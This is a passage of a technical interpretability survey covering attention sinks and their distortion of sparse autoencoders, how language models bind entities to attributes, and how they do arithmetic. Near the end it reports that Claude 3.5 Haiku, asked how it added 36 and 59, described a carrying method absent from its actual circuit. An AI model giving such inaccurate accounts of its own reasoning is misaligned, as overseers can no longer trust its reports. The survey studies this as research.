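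They conclude from this that outliers are useful, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues call spikes an artefact of the architecture. The two groups' results conflict directly only for DynamicTanh. DynamicTanh gave slightly better perplexity than normalisation in the 7B experiments, but in the 2B experiments it raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216, which makes perplexity about 29% higher. Learning rates may explain some of the gap. In the 2B experiments, DynamicTanh without gates converged only at a learning rate of 0.0005, about a ninth of the normal model's rate. Sun, Canziani and colleagues normally used 0.0003, so their baseline may have had less of an advantage.

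Despite this conflict, gating provides fairly strong evidence that sinks and massive activations come from the architecture and not from language. Two groups trained gated models next to ordinary ones and found that the gated models predicted as well or slightly better, with far weaker sinks. In a gated model, the gates still control how much each head contributes at every token, and they are computed from the whole vector. An explanation of such a model therefore has to cover the gates, though it no longer has to account for a giant constant in the residual stream.

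### Effects on sparse dictionaries

Most models studied with SAEs have ordinary attention, so their dictionaries have to reconstruct activation spikes. Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error for the first token's vector is extremely small relative to the vector's size. But when they replaced that vector in GPT-2 Small with its reconstruction, predictions at the first position worsened more than predictions elsewhere.

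The late cancellation of the spike would explain this. Suppose the first vector has a length of 3,000, ordinary vectors have a length of 100, and the SAE misses 0.1% of the first vector's squared length. The error then has a length of $\sqrt{0.001} \times 3{,}000$, or about 95. A late layer subtracts the spike but not the error, so an error nearly as long as an ordinary vector remains when the model predicts the second token. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that the large component is used when later tokens attend to it and disappears before the output.

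*Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that reconstruction error is close to zero for the first few tokens and rises quickly after that. However, its evaluation excludes special tokens, including the start token, which is the most important attention sink. These figures therefore don't measure how well the dictionaries reconstruct that sink.

#### A dense latent for one token

Spikes can also create dense latents. When Gao and colleagues examined SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, the third most frequently active latent always represented the first position in the text. Its activation was between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token, but it also fired weakly on about 30% of all tokens, in no pattern they could interpret. They suspect the weak activations occur because other directions overlap with the spike's direction. This latent is dense by the usual definition, although it represents something that happens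 once per text.

The latent also had an opposite partner, which Gao and colleagues interpreted as a training failure that exists to cancel the first latent's spurious activity. Signed quantities account for most antipodal pairs in Gemma 2 2B, but both explanations could be right for different pairs.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun et al., 2024) provides a test of whether those weak activations matter. It compares an ordinary SAE with an end-to-end variant, trained to preserve the model's output and its activations at later layers. At layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, the ordinary SAE had a cluster of 593 latents in a region where the variant had only two. The latents in the cluster had no common theme, but they all pointed partly away from the direction in which activations vary most, which was almost exactly the direction of the first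 token's spike.

Braun and colleagues then replaced the component along this direction, at every position after the first, with its value from an unrelated text. This barely changed the model's predictions, with a KL divergence of 0.01, lower than for any of the next 29 directions of greatest variance. The end-to-end SAE's reconstruction of the component correlated with the true value at 0.996 on the first token but only 0.262 elsewhere, where the component has little effect on predictions. The ordinary SAE reproduced it accurately at every position, because its training objective rewards capturing variance whether or not the model uses it.

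The 593 latents may not all be wasted. Braun and colleagues picked out the cluster by eye on a two-dimensional map, and some of the latents in it were individually interpretable. The latents point only partly along the inert direction, so they may also encode other things. Even if the whole cluster were useless, it would be less than 2% of the ordinary SAE's roughly 33,000 working latents.

#### Inflated scores and unstable latents

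Delisle and Tan measured the wider damage by training TopK SAEs at the middle layer of ten models. The first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, held between 70% and 99.9% of all the variance, which they attribute to massive activations. If $w$ is this share and the SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} \approx (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

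where $\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$ is the share of the remaining variance that the SAE misses. For Qwen2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. Leaving out the first token helps in some models and not in others. It reduced the component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen2.5 7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

The dominant direction also makes dictionaries unstable. Let $v$ be that direction and $u$ any direction at right angles to it. One latent pointing along $v$ can rebuild it, but so can two latents together:

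$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\frac{v + u}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\frac{v - u}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The parts along $u$ cancel, so every choice of $u$ works equally well. A TopK objective does not favor any one solution as long as active slots are available, and different training runs reach different solutions. Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 such latents per dictionary, about 1% of the total, and call them tiles.

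Tiles look important in ablation tests because removing one of the two latents above leaves an uncancelled $u$ component unrelated to the text. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random across the affected models. For the top latents in four models, removing only the part outside the first component reproduced at least 88% of the damage on average. Ranking latents by ablation damage would therefore put training artefacts at the top.

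An L1 penalty largely fixes the instability, because the pair needs $\sqrt{2}$ times as much total activation as the single latent. In GPT-2, adding this penalty to the TopK objective raised the share of top latents that recurred across runs from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or error. Delisle and Tan prefer to remove the first component before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In affected models, this raised the share from a range of 4% to 39.5% to at least 73%.

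The same observation may explain the antipodal pair in Gemma 2 2B that nobody has been able to interpret. The pair lies along the first principal component, which holds 78% of the variance at the middle layer. If this component is a sink direction, as it is in GPT-2, the pair would be a by-product of the spike, and replacing its value on ordinary tokens should hardly affect the output. This would be easy to check with Braun and colleagues' method.

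Removing the spike direction leaves most of the SAE error in place, for reasons unrelated to sinks. In the models that Delisle and Tan tested, ordinary SAEs missed between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the first component. Removing the spike direction lowered that error by about a third in Qwen2.5 7B, from 33% to roughly 22%, but by less than 5% in the other models.

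## How models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity

The vector at an attention sink is nearly the same in every text, but much of the information a model needs applies only to the text it is processing. After "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Bangkok", a model should answer "Bangkok" when asked where Bob lives. Its weights can't contain this fact because it comes from the text, so the activations have to record which person goes with which city. Researchers call this the binding problem.

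A list of active concepts doesn't show which attribute belongs to which entity. If Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Bangkok, the list contains "Alice", "Bob", "Paris" and "Bangkok", and it would contain the same four concepts if they swapped cities. A dictionary could have a latent for every possible pairing, but 1,000 names and 1,000 cities would require a million latents for this one relation. A model would need far fewer reusable tags. It can mark Alice and Paris with one tag and Bob and Bangkok with another, then use the same two tags for different pairs in the next text.

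### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do this by adding vectors. In their account, the activation for an entity or attribute is the sum of its content and a binding vector, which marks the pair it belongs to. For the pair numbered $k$, counting from zero, with entity $e$ and attribute $a$:

$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

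To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the attribute whose binding vector matches Bob's. The two vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ don't have to be equal, as long as the model can match them.

They tested two predictions of this account on LLaMA 30B, using texts that place two people in the capital cities of two countries. One prediction, factorisability, is that only the content and tag in each activation affect the answer. They replaced the activation for the first country in one text with the activation for the first country in another. The model then linked the first person to the new country, and its answer about the second person didn't change.

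The other prediction is position independence, which means that the pairing depends on the tags rather than on the tokens' locations. LLaMA encodes location separately from content, so the researchers could make the attention heads treat an activation as if it were elsewhere in the text. They moved the two people's activations past each other step by step. If the pairing depended on location, swapping the people's positions would have swapped the answers, but the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small, gradual effect, because the model is somewhat biased towards whichever country comes later, regardless of whom it belongs to.

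A third experiment changed the tags directly. Feng and Steinhardt could not observe $b_A(1)$ on its own, so they estimated the difference $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$ by averaging over 500 samples, which cancels out the contents. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should swap their tags without changing their contents. The table gives the share of answers that still matched the original text, corrected for any general preference for one of the two countries.

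| Intervention | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of tags restores the right answers because each person's tag again matches the tag of the right country. This is strong evidence that the model uses the match between the tags, at least in short texts with two pairs. The researchers held the other activations in the text fixed in all of these experiments, so the results concern how the model uses the tags, not how it creates them.

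The valid tags seem to fill a continuous subspace. In LLaMA 13B, Feng and Steinhardt erased the binding information from a text with two entity-attribute pairs, then added new vectors made by mixing the differences between known tags. The new vectors worked well as tags, even when the mixtures had negative coefficients, as long as the two pairs' vectors were far enough apart. When the vectors were close together, accuracy fell towards chance (50%).

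The tags also carry over between topics. In texts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, the task's own difference vectors gave 88%. Vectors from texts about fruit gave 80%, those from texts about coloured shapes gave 71%, and those from biographies gave only 47%. Every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model in the study used binding vectors, although the researchers found a different mechanism on one question-answering task.

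### Reading statements from the binding subspace

Averages reveal only the tags that occur in the sample texts. To find the whole subspace, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, looked for a matrix $H$ such that $b_E(k)^{\top} H\, b_A(k')$ is large only when $k = k'$. They worked with Tulu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions:

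1. They took a text with two pairs and moved both entities' tags to their midpoint, and both attributes' tags to theirs. The model could then only guess.
2. They added a vector $x$ to the first entity and subtracted it from the second, and did the same with a vector $y$ for the attributes.
3. They measured the average probability of the right answer, $F(x, y)$.
4. They computed $H$ as the second derivative of $F$, once with respect to $x$ and once with respect to $y$.

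The method uses a second derivative because neither vector changes $F$ on its own. If only the entities differ, for example, the model still can't distinguish the attributes, and $F$ stays at one half. The simplest function with this property is $F \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + x^{\top} H y$, and its mixed second derivative is $H$.

The 50 most important dimensions of $H$ were enough to swap bindings. They also worked for swaps involving a third entity, although the calculation had used texts with only two. A subspace that the researchers trained directly on swaps in two-entity texts did not generalise to a third entity.

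They then built propositional probes, which read statements such as "Greg works as a nurse" from the activations. Simple linear classifiers detect names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. For each country, occupation or food, the probe picks the name whose activation is most similar within the binding subspace. They trained the classifiers on template sentences about two people and tested the probes on harder texts. The scores below measure the overlap between the statements a method produces and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

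| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probe |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories translated into Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Spanish stories, after training the model to answer them wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The last two rows suggest that a model can store the right pairing and still give a wrong answer. But the probes got all six statements right in only 26% of the Spanish stories. With three people in a text, similarity in the subspace no longer clearly separated the second person from the third. Feng and colleagues concluded that their method might be too noisy for more than two entities.

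### Ordering identifiers and lookbacks

These results are now mainly of historical interest as an account of the mechanism. They established that models use tags, but they showed little about what the tags contain or how attention finds a match, and they came from very short texts. In 2024, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found that the tags contain an ordering ID, which records whether an entity came first, second or third. This is consistent with position independence because the model writes the ID when it reads the entity, and changing the token's apparent location afterwards doesn't change the ID.

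Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model uses these IDs. They gave the model stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. They call the central mechanism a lookback. The model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to some content, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token that will need that content. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses and retrieves the payload next to the match.

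In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, answering the question takes two lookbacks:

1. By about layer 34, the tokens for the characters and containers carry their ordering IDs.
2. In layers 33 to 38, each drink's token holds the IDs of its character and container as an address, with the drink's own ordering ID as the payload.
3. The last token of the prompt receives the IDs of the character and container in the question. They act as pointers and retrieve the ordering ID of the right drink.
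4. Between layers 52 and 56, that ID serves as the pointer in a second lookback, which retrieves the drink itself.

The best evidence for this sequence is an intervention that makes the model give an answer it gave in neither original run. In one story the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. In another the right answer is tea, which comes first. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's vector from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", so the vector must have contained something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the coffee story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the vector contained the drink itself.

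The effects were consistent across 80 test cases, and the researchers found similar mechanisms in Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B. However, they used only stories for which the model had already answered correctly. The stories also had just two characters, so a tag that distinguishes first from second is enough to tell them apart.

### Three ways to find a pair in a long list

With longer lists, order alone isn't enough. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups of entities. They distinguished three kinds of pointer that a model can use to find an answer, and designed pairs of texts in which each kind leads to a different word.

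For example, in one text Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the second text into the first, just before the model would retrieve its answer.

| Mechanism | What the copied vector points to | Resulting answer |
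|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair in the list | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |

The reflexive pointer, which points to the answer from the answer's own token, exists because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", "Tim" comes before "tea", so Tim's token can't hold any information about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search for a name with "tea" attached, and has to get a pointer to "Tim" in an earlier step.

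Before retrieval, the copied vector contains a pointer rather than the word "pie" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with a source text whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the receiving text. Copying the vector at the layer before retrieval did not make the model output "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to, but copying it one layer later did.

In Gemma 2 2B, with a list of 20 groups, the positional pointer almost fully determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right position, so the signal was imprecise but still present. This explains why position seemed sufficient in earlier experiments, where every pair was near the start or end of the list.

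The researchers summarised the mixture in a formula for the score of group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2(i_P)\right) + w_{\text{lex}}(i_L)\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}(i_R)\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups the three pointers lead to. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the position, and each other term raises the score of only one group. On one task with Gemma 2 2B, the formula scored 0.95 for agreement with the model's predictions, where 1 is perfect, while a purely positional account scored 0.44.

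That gap exaggerates the role of the extra pointers. The 0.44 is for a version in which position picks out exactly one group, and it is lower than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. A blurred positional term alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer stood within its group. The formula also describes probabilities averaged over 150 runs for each combination of pointers, so it may not predict a single answer well.

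When Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the text with filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical pointer weakened and the positional one became more blurred. The first half of the list, except for the first group, had almost no usable positional signal. They suggest that this may be why language models often overlook information in the middle of a long text.

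### A grid of entities and relations

In ordinary text, one entity has many attributes. A table might be made in Australia and designed in France, so tagging both countries as belonging to the table doesn't distinguish where it was made from where it was designed. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B encode both the entity an attribute belongs to and the relation between them. A regression on activations from layer 15 could predict the numbers identifying the entity and the relation almost perfectly from two to five dimensions. When plotted in two of these dimensions, the attributes form a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

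The model uses this grid. When Dai and colleagues moved an attribute's activation across the plane, the model favoured the attribute most when the activation was in the right cell, and less as it moved away. Shifting a vector in the question by one step along the relation axis lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell. Disturbing a random subspace had little or no effect.

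The axes reflect meaning as well as order, since relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", lie close together. The position of the grid also varies with the topic. A projection fitted to texts on one topic often predicted the numbers poorly on another, and did better after the researchers shifted the activations to compensate. But the formula for this shift has a separate value for each cell, and separate shifts could line up almost any two sets of cells. A single shift that worked for the whole grid would be more convincing.

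A shift that a topic adds equally to all of its tags would also fit the older finding that tags carry over between topics. Feng and Steinhardt transferred only the differences between tags, and such a shift cancels out when one tag is subtracted from another.

### When models mix up entities

Models can fail to use a binding they have stored. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, lists of eight noun–action pairs followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. They trained a linear probe to read the right action from the model's activations. When the models answered wrongly, the probe was right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight actions. When the researchers changed only the noun in the question, the probe's answer followed the change, so the probe wasn't just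 detecting which actions were present.

A third is well above chance, but the probe also failed in the other two-thirds of errors. The binding may have been missing from the activations, or the probe may have been unable to read it. Some of the bindings it could read were also useful for correcting the model's answers. In a version with six pairs, pushing the activations towards the probe's answer whenever it disagreed with the model raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. These gains depended on choosing the layer and strength of the push for each model. With fixed settings, on four other small models, even pushing towards the known right answer corrected at most 38% of errors.

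A different kind of failure occurs when a single token has to hold two bindings. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3 32B descriptions of eight characters. While the model processed one character's description, a probe could recover both that character's trait and the previous character's. The two traits were encoded in nearly unrelated directions, so "this character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" have separate codes. The model used the code for the previous character to answer who came after Alice in the list. But changing that code had almost no effect on whether the model answered that someone was tall, or on which character it named as tall, even though the code contained this information.

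Bogdan and Lindsey then tried sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which link "food" to each person through a different verb. A second sentence reversed the roles for drinks. Qwen3 32B was barely better than chance at completing statements about who prepared what, and several much larger models often failed. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently on the combined sentences, but the researchers could test only these models' answers, so how they do it is unknown.

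Some mix-ups have other causes. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents always chose the right tool but sometimes applied it to the wrong item, for example by emailing the wrong Alex. In some of the tasks, several items fitted the request, so better internal tags wouldn't have helped.

### What a sparse dictionary can show

At the token "Bangkok", an SAE has to reconstruct the sum $f_A(\text{Bangkok}) + b_A(1)$. A large dictionary may well have a latent for Bangkok, but it will have latents for the binding vector $b_A(1)$ only if that vector is long enough to justify the sparsity penalty. Otherwise, the vector will end up in the reconstruction error, even though the model can't answer the question without it.

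If the dictionary does have a latent for $b_A(1)$, it would fire on "Bangkok" in one text, "tea" in another and "nurse" in a third, and a person looking at these examples would see no common theme. A label such as "belongs to the second entity" would be more accurate, but a reader would still need the earlier text to know which entity it refers to. The context-binding latents in Gemma 2 2B may be of this kind.

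Even that label might not hold in every text. If the topic shifts the whole grid, a latent with a fixed direction and threshold could fire on the second entity in one text and the third in another. A dictionary could also divide a continuous subspace in many ways, unless the tags that models produce cluster around a few points. So even a latent shown to affect the answer may not have a fixed meaning.

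The closest direct evidence comes from *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026), which used a different kind of sparse dictionary. It has one direction for each word in the vocabulary, chosen because activity along it tends to make the model output that word. The paper tested three models on sentences in which, for instance, a doctor treats someone or is treated by them. A linear probe could identify who did what almost perfectly from the full residual stream, but it did worse on the sparse part than on a random subspace of the same rank. The sparse part therefore captured which concepts were present but mostly not their roles.

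This shows that a sparse description can omit bindings that the model has stored, but an SAE might do better. Dawlah and colleagues used a dictionary in which every direction stands for a word, and no single word means "the one who did it". An SAE learns its directions from the activations, so it could have latents for roles or tags. The separation also wasn't complete, because in one of the three models, Gemma 3 27B, removing the ten most active word directions damaged binding in particular.

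Another difficulty is that binding is a relation between two vectors, whereas a latent describes one. In the matrix account, whether Bob and Bangkok belong together depends on the product $b_E(k)^{\top} H\, b_A(k')$, and computing it requires both tokens. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports a similar result for a single vector that summarises a whole input. Linear probes were the worst at recovering which features belonged to the same object, while quadratic probes, which can multiply coordinates together, were nearly as good as a deep network.

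Circuit graphs usually leave out the match between tags, because they freeze the attention weights. One can extend the graphs by splitting a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of latents. If latent $i$ is active on the last token $t$ and latent $j$ on an earlier token $s$, their contribution, leaving out scaling factors, is

$$z_i(t)\, z_j(s)\; D_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, D_j$$

where $W_{QK}$ is the matrix that the head uses to compare tokens. A pair of latents can then have a stable meaning, namely that their tokens belong together, even if neither has one alone. This only works if the dictionary has captured the tags. Otherwise the match will appear in the terms that involve the residue.

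Researchers could test this by replacing the activations with an SAE's reconstruction, without adding back the residue, and then repeating the tag swaps. If the model still answers correctly before a swap and reverses its answers afterward, the dictionary contains the tags. If it still names a city from the text but confuses Alice's city with Bob's, the tags are in the residue.

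## Arithmetic as many small heuristics

Binding helps a model find an answer that is already in the text, but the model has to compute the answer to "36 + 59 =". Even small models can do this in one pass, without writing out steps. Arithmetic is a good test of sparse explanations because we know several correct methods and can check whether the model uses one of them.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favour some answers over others, rather than with an algorithm. This result is now dated, because two of the four models in the study, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, got fewer than a third of additions right, and later work has found more order among the same kinds of neurons.

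### Locating the circuit

Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3 8B. They used problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number and the answer is a single token, so the model produces the whole answer in one prediction. To find the components that matter, they replaced one component's activation at a time with its activation from a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They counted a component as important if the replacement made the other problem's answer more likely or the original answer less likely.

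Only a few attention heads mattered, and they mostly copied the numbers and the operator to the last token. The MLPs from layer 16 onwards then wrote the answer there. When the researchers replaced the activation of each component outside this circuit with its average, the circuit scored 0.96, where the full model scores 1. The score compares the right answer's logit with the largest logit, so it doesn't mean the circuit got 96% of answers right.

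Repeating the patching on single neurons showed that about 200 per layer (1.5%) were enough for a high score, or 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each of the four operations.

### What a heuristic neuron does

Like a latent, a neuron writes along a fixed direction, so it always directly affects the logits of the same answers. For example, one neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the logits of the correct answer, 158, and of nearby numbers. The table lists the types of heuristic that the researchers defined.

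| Type | Example of when the neuron fires |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | A number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers often don't promote answers directly. They seem to provide information for later layers.

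To label a neuron, Nikankin and colleagues compared the problems a heuristic covers with an equal number of problems on which the neuron was most active. The neuron got the label if the two sets overlapped by at least 60%. By this test, 91% of the neurons implemented at least one heuristic. But the test is lenient for broad heuristics. Half of all numbers are even, so a neuron unrelated to parity would score about 50% on "the first number is even". The researchers also tried many versions of each type of heuristic, including 83 combinations of divisor and remainder, which gave each neuron more chances to pass.

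### Removing the heuristics

Ablations give better evidence that the labels are meaningful. When the researchers set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still solved most of the covered problems because other heuristics favoured the right answer.

In a second test, they removed neurons from all the heuristics that cover a particular problem. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons from heuristics that don't cover it. The labels therefore predict which neurons are important for a given problem.

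The heuristics don't predict which problems the model will get wrong. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker.

Nikankin and colleagues also tracked the heuristics through the training of Pythia 6.9B, from step 23,000 to step 143,000, and found that the final set formed gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that already had their final role accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so they saw no sign that heuristics had replaced an earlier method. However, the finished model solved only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions, and a model that becomes good at arithmetic might develop differently.

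### Later tests

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared equations, Python code and word problems in three Llama 3 models and found a set of heuristic neurons that mattered in all three formats. When Llama 3 8B solved a problem as code or as a word problem but failed on the equation, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected over 97% of additions and subtractions. This shows that the neurons carry the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how they compute it, because both runs used the same numbers and the copied activations may already have contained the result. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons, and at most 25% for the other operations, were labeled with exactly the same types of heuristic in every format, though the labels usually overlapped.

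Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that different groups of neurons handle different digits, even in models that read a number like 347 as one token. They gave a model 347 + 231, which is 578, and copied in the activations of the "units" neurons from 261 + 512, which is 773. If the model handles each digit separately, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates were about half that in the 70-billion-parameter version. Together, the groups contain about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer, so they are far from compact. Many of these neurons may respond to a digit without contributing much to the answer.

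Language models also use heuristics outside arithmetic. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes separate rules for the number and the unit. The correct method would first convert both quantities to the same unit.

### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's 2025 circuit graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku show how heuristics combine on a single sum. They use the latents of a cross-layer transcoder instead of neurons. For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths:

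- **Rough size:** latents for the approximate size of each number activate one for "about 36 plus about 60", which activates one for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which activates one for sums ending in 5.

Both paths affect the logits, and their effects add up. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The size path subtracts half a point for each step away from 92, and the last-digit path adds 6 points to every number that ends in 5.

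| Possible answer | Size path | Last-digit path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | −3.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 | −1.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 105 | −6.5 | 6 | −0.5 |

The size path alone would give 92, and the last-digit path alone can't distinguish 85 from 95, but together they give 95. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. The model also doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1 from 6 + 9, because the estimate already includes it.

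Anthropic's researchers tested the paths by suppressing latents. Without the signal that one number ends in 6, Haiku's answer was 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. Without the signal for 9, the answer was 91. When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which doesn't appear in the graph.

The middle step in each path is there for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold, a latent's input is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second, $g(a,b) = p(a) + q(b)$. It follows that

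$$g(1,4) + g(2,3) = g(1,3) + g(2,4)$$

A latent that reads the two numbers directly adds a contribution from each and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. If it fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four contributions. Neither 1 + 3 nor 2 + 4 equals 5, so no latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The model first needs latents for particular combinations, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9".

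If a model adds in this way, an estimate that is too far off should make the answer wrong by a multiple of 10. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that 93% of GPT-J's mistakes and all of GPT-4's were of this kind. But forgetting to carry also gives an answer that is off by 10, so the errors alone don't show which method a model uses.

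### Addition as rotation

Other researchers describe addition as a compact algorithm. They start from the observation that models represent numbers partly as waves, called Fourier features. A wave with a period of 10 has the same value at 5, 15 and 95, so it encodes the last digit. A wave with a period of 2 encodes whether a number is even, and waves with very long periods encode its rough size.

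Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) until it solved 99.7% of sums of numbers up to 260. They then filtered either the long or the short waves out of its layers' outputs. The table shows the accuracy after each kind of filtering.

| Filtered layers | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

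Removing long waves from the MLPs caused errors of 10, 50 or 100, while removing short waves from attention caused errors smaller than 6. These results match the two paths in Haiku. The split between attention and MLPs may be specific to this fine-tuned model, since MLPs do most of the computation in the other models discussed here.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a full procedure for GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In their account, a model represents a number $a$ with nine values:

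$$B(a) = \left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each period gives a circle, and the plain value $a$ stretches the circles into a kind of helix. The model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, like turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
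| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The numbers 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so a little noise would cause mistakes if the model used that circle alone. They are 180° apart on the circle with period 2, so the short periods turn a rough estimate into an exact answer.

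To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and patched in the helix's nine-value approximation of the right number. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.21. Patching in the full vector raised it by 8.34, and patching in only the nine directions of greatest variance raised it by 6.13. They also found that 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. Replacing the inputs of those neurons with fitted waves kept about 75% of the performance.

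Their account doesn't explain the central step, which is how the model gets from two angles to their sum. The natural way is the identity

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

which requires multiplying a value from one number by a value from the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models do something like this but couldn't isolate it. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama than in the other two models. On some other tasks, such as integer division, the helix did worse than the directions of greatest variance, so the models' representation of numbers must contain more than the helix.

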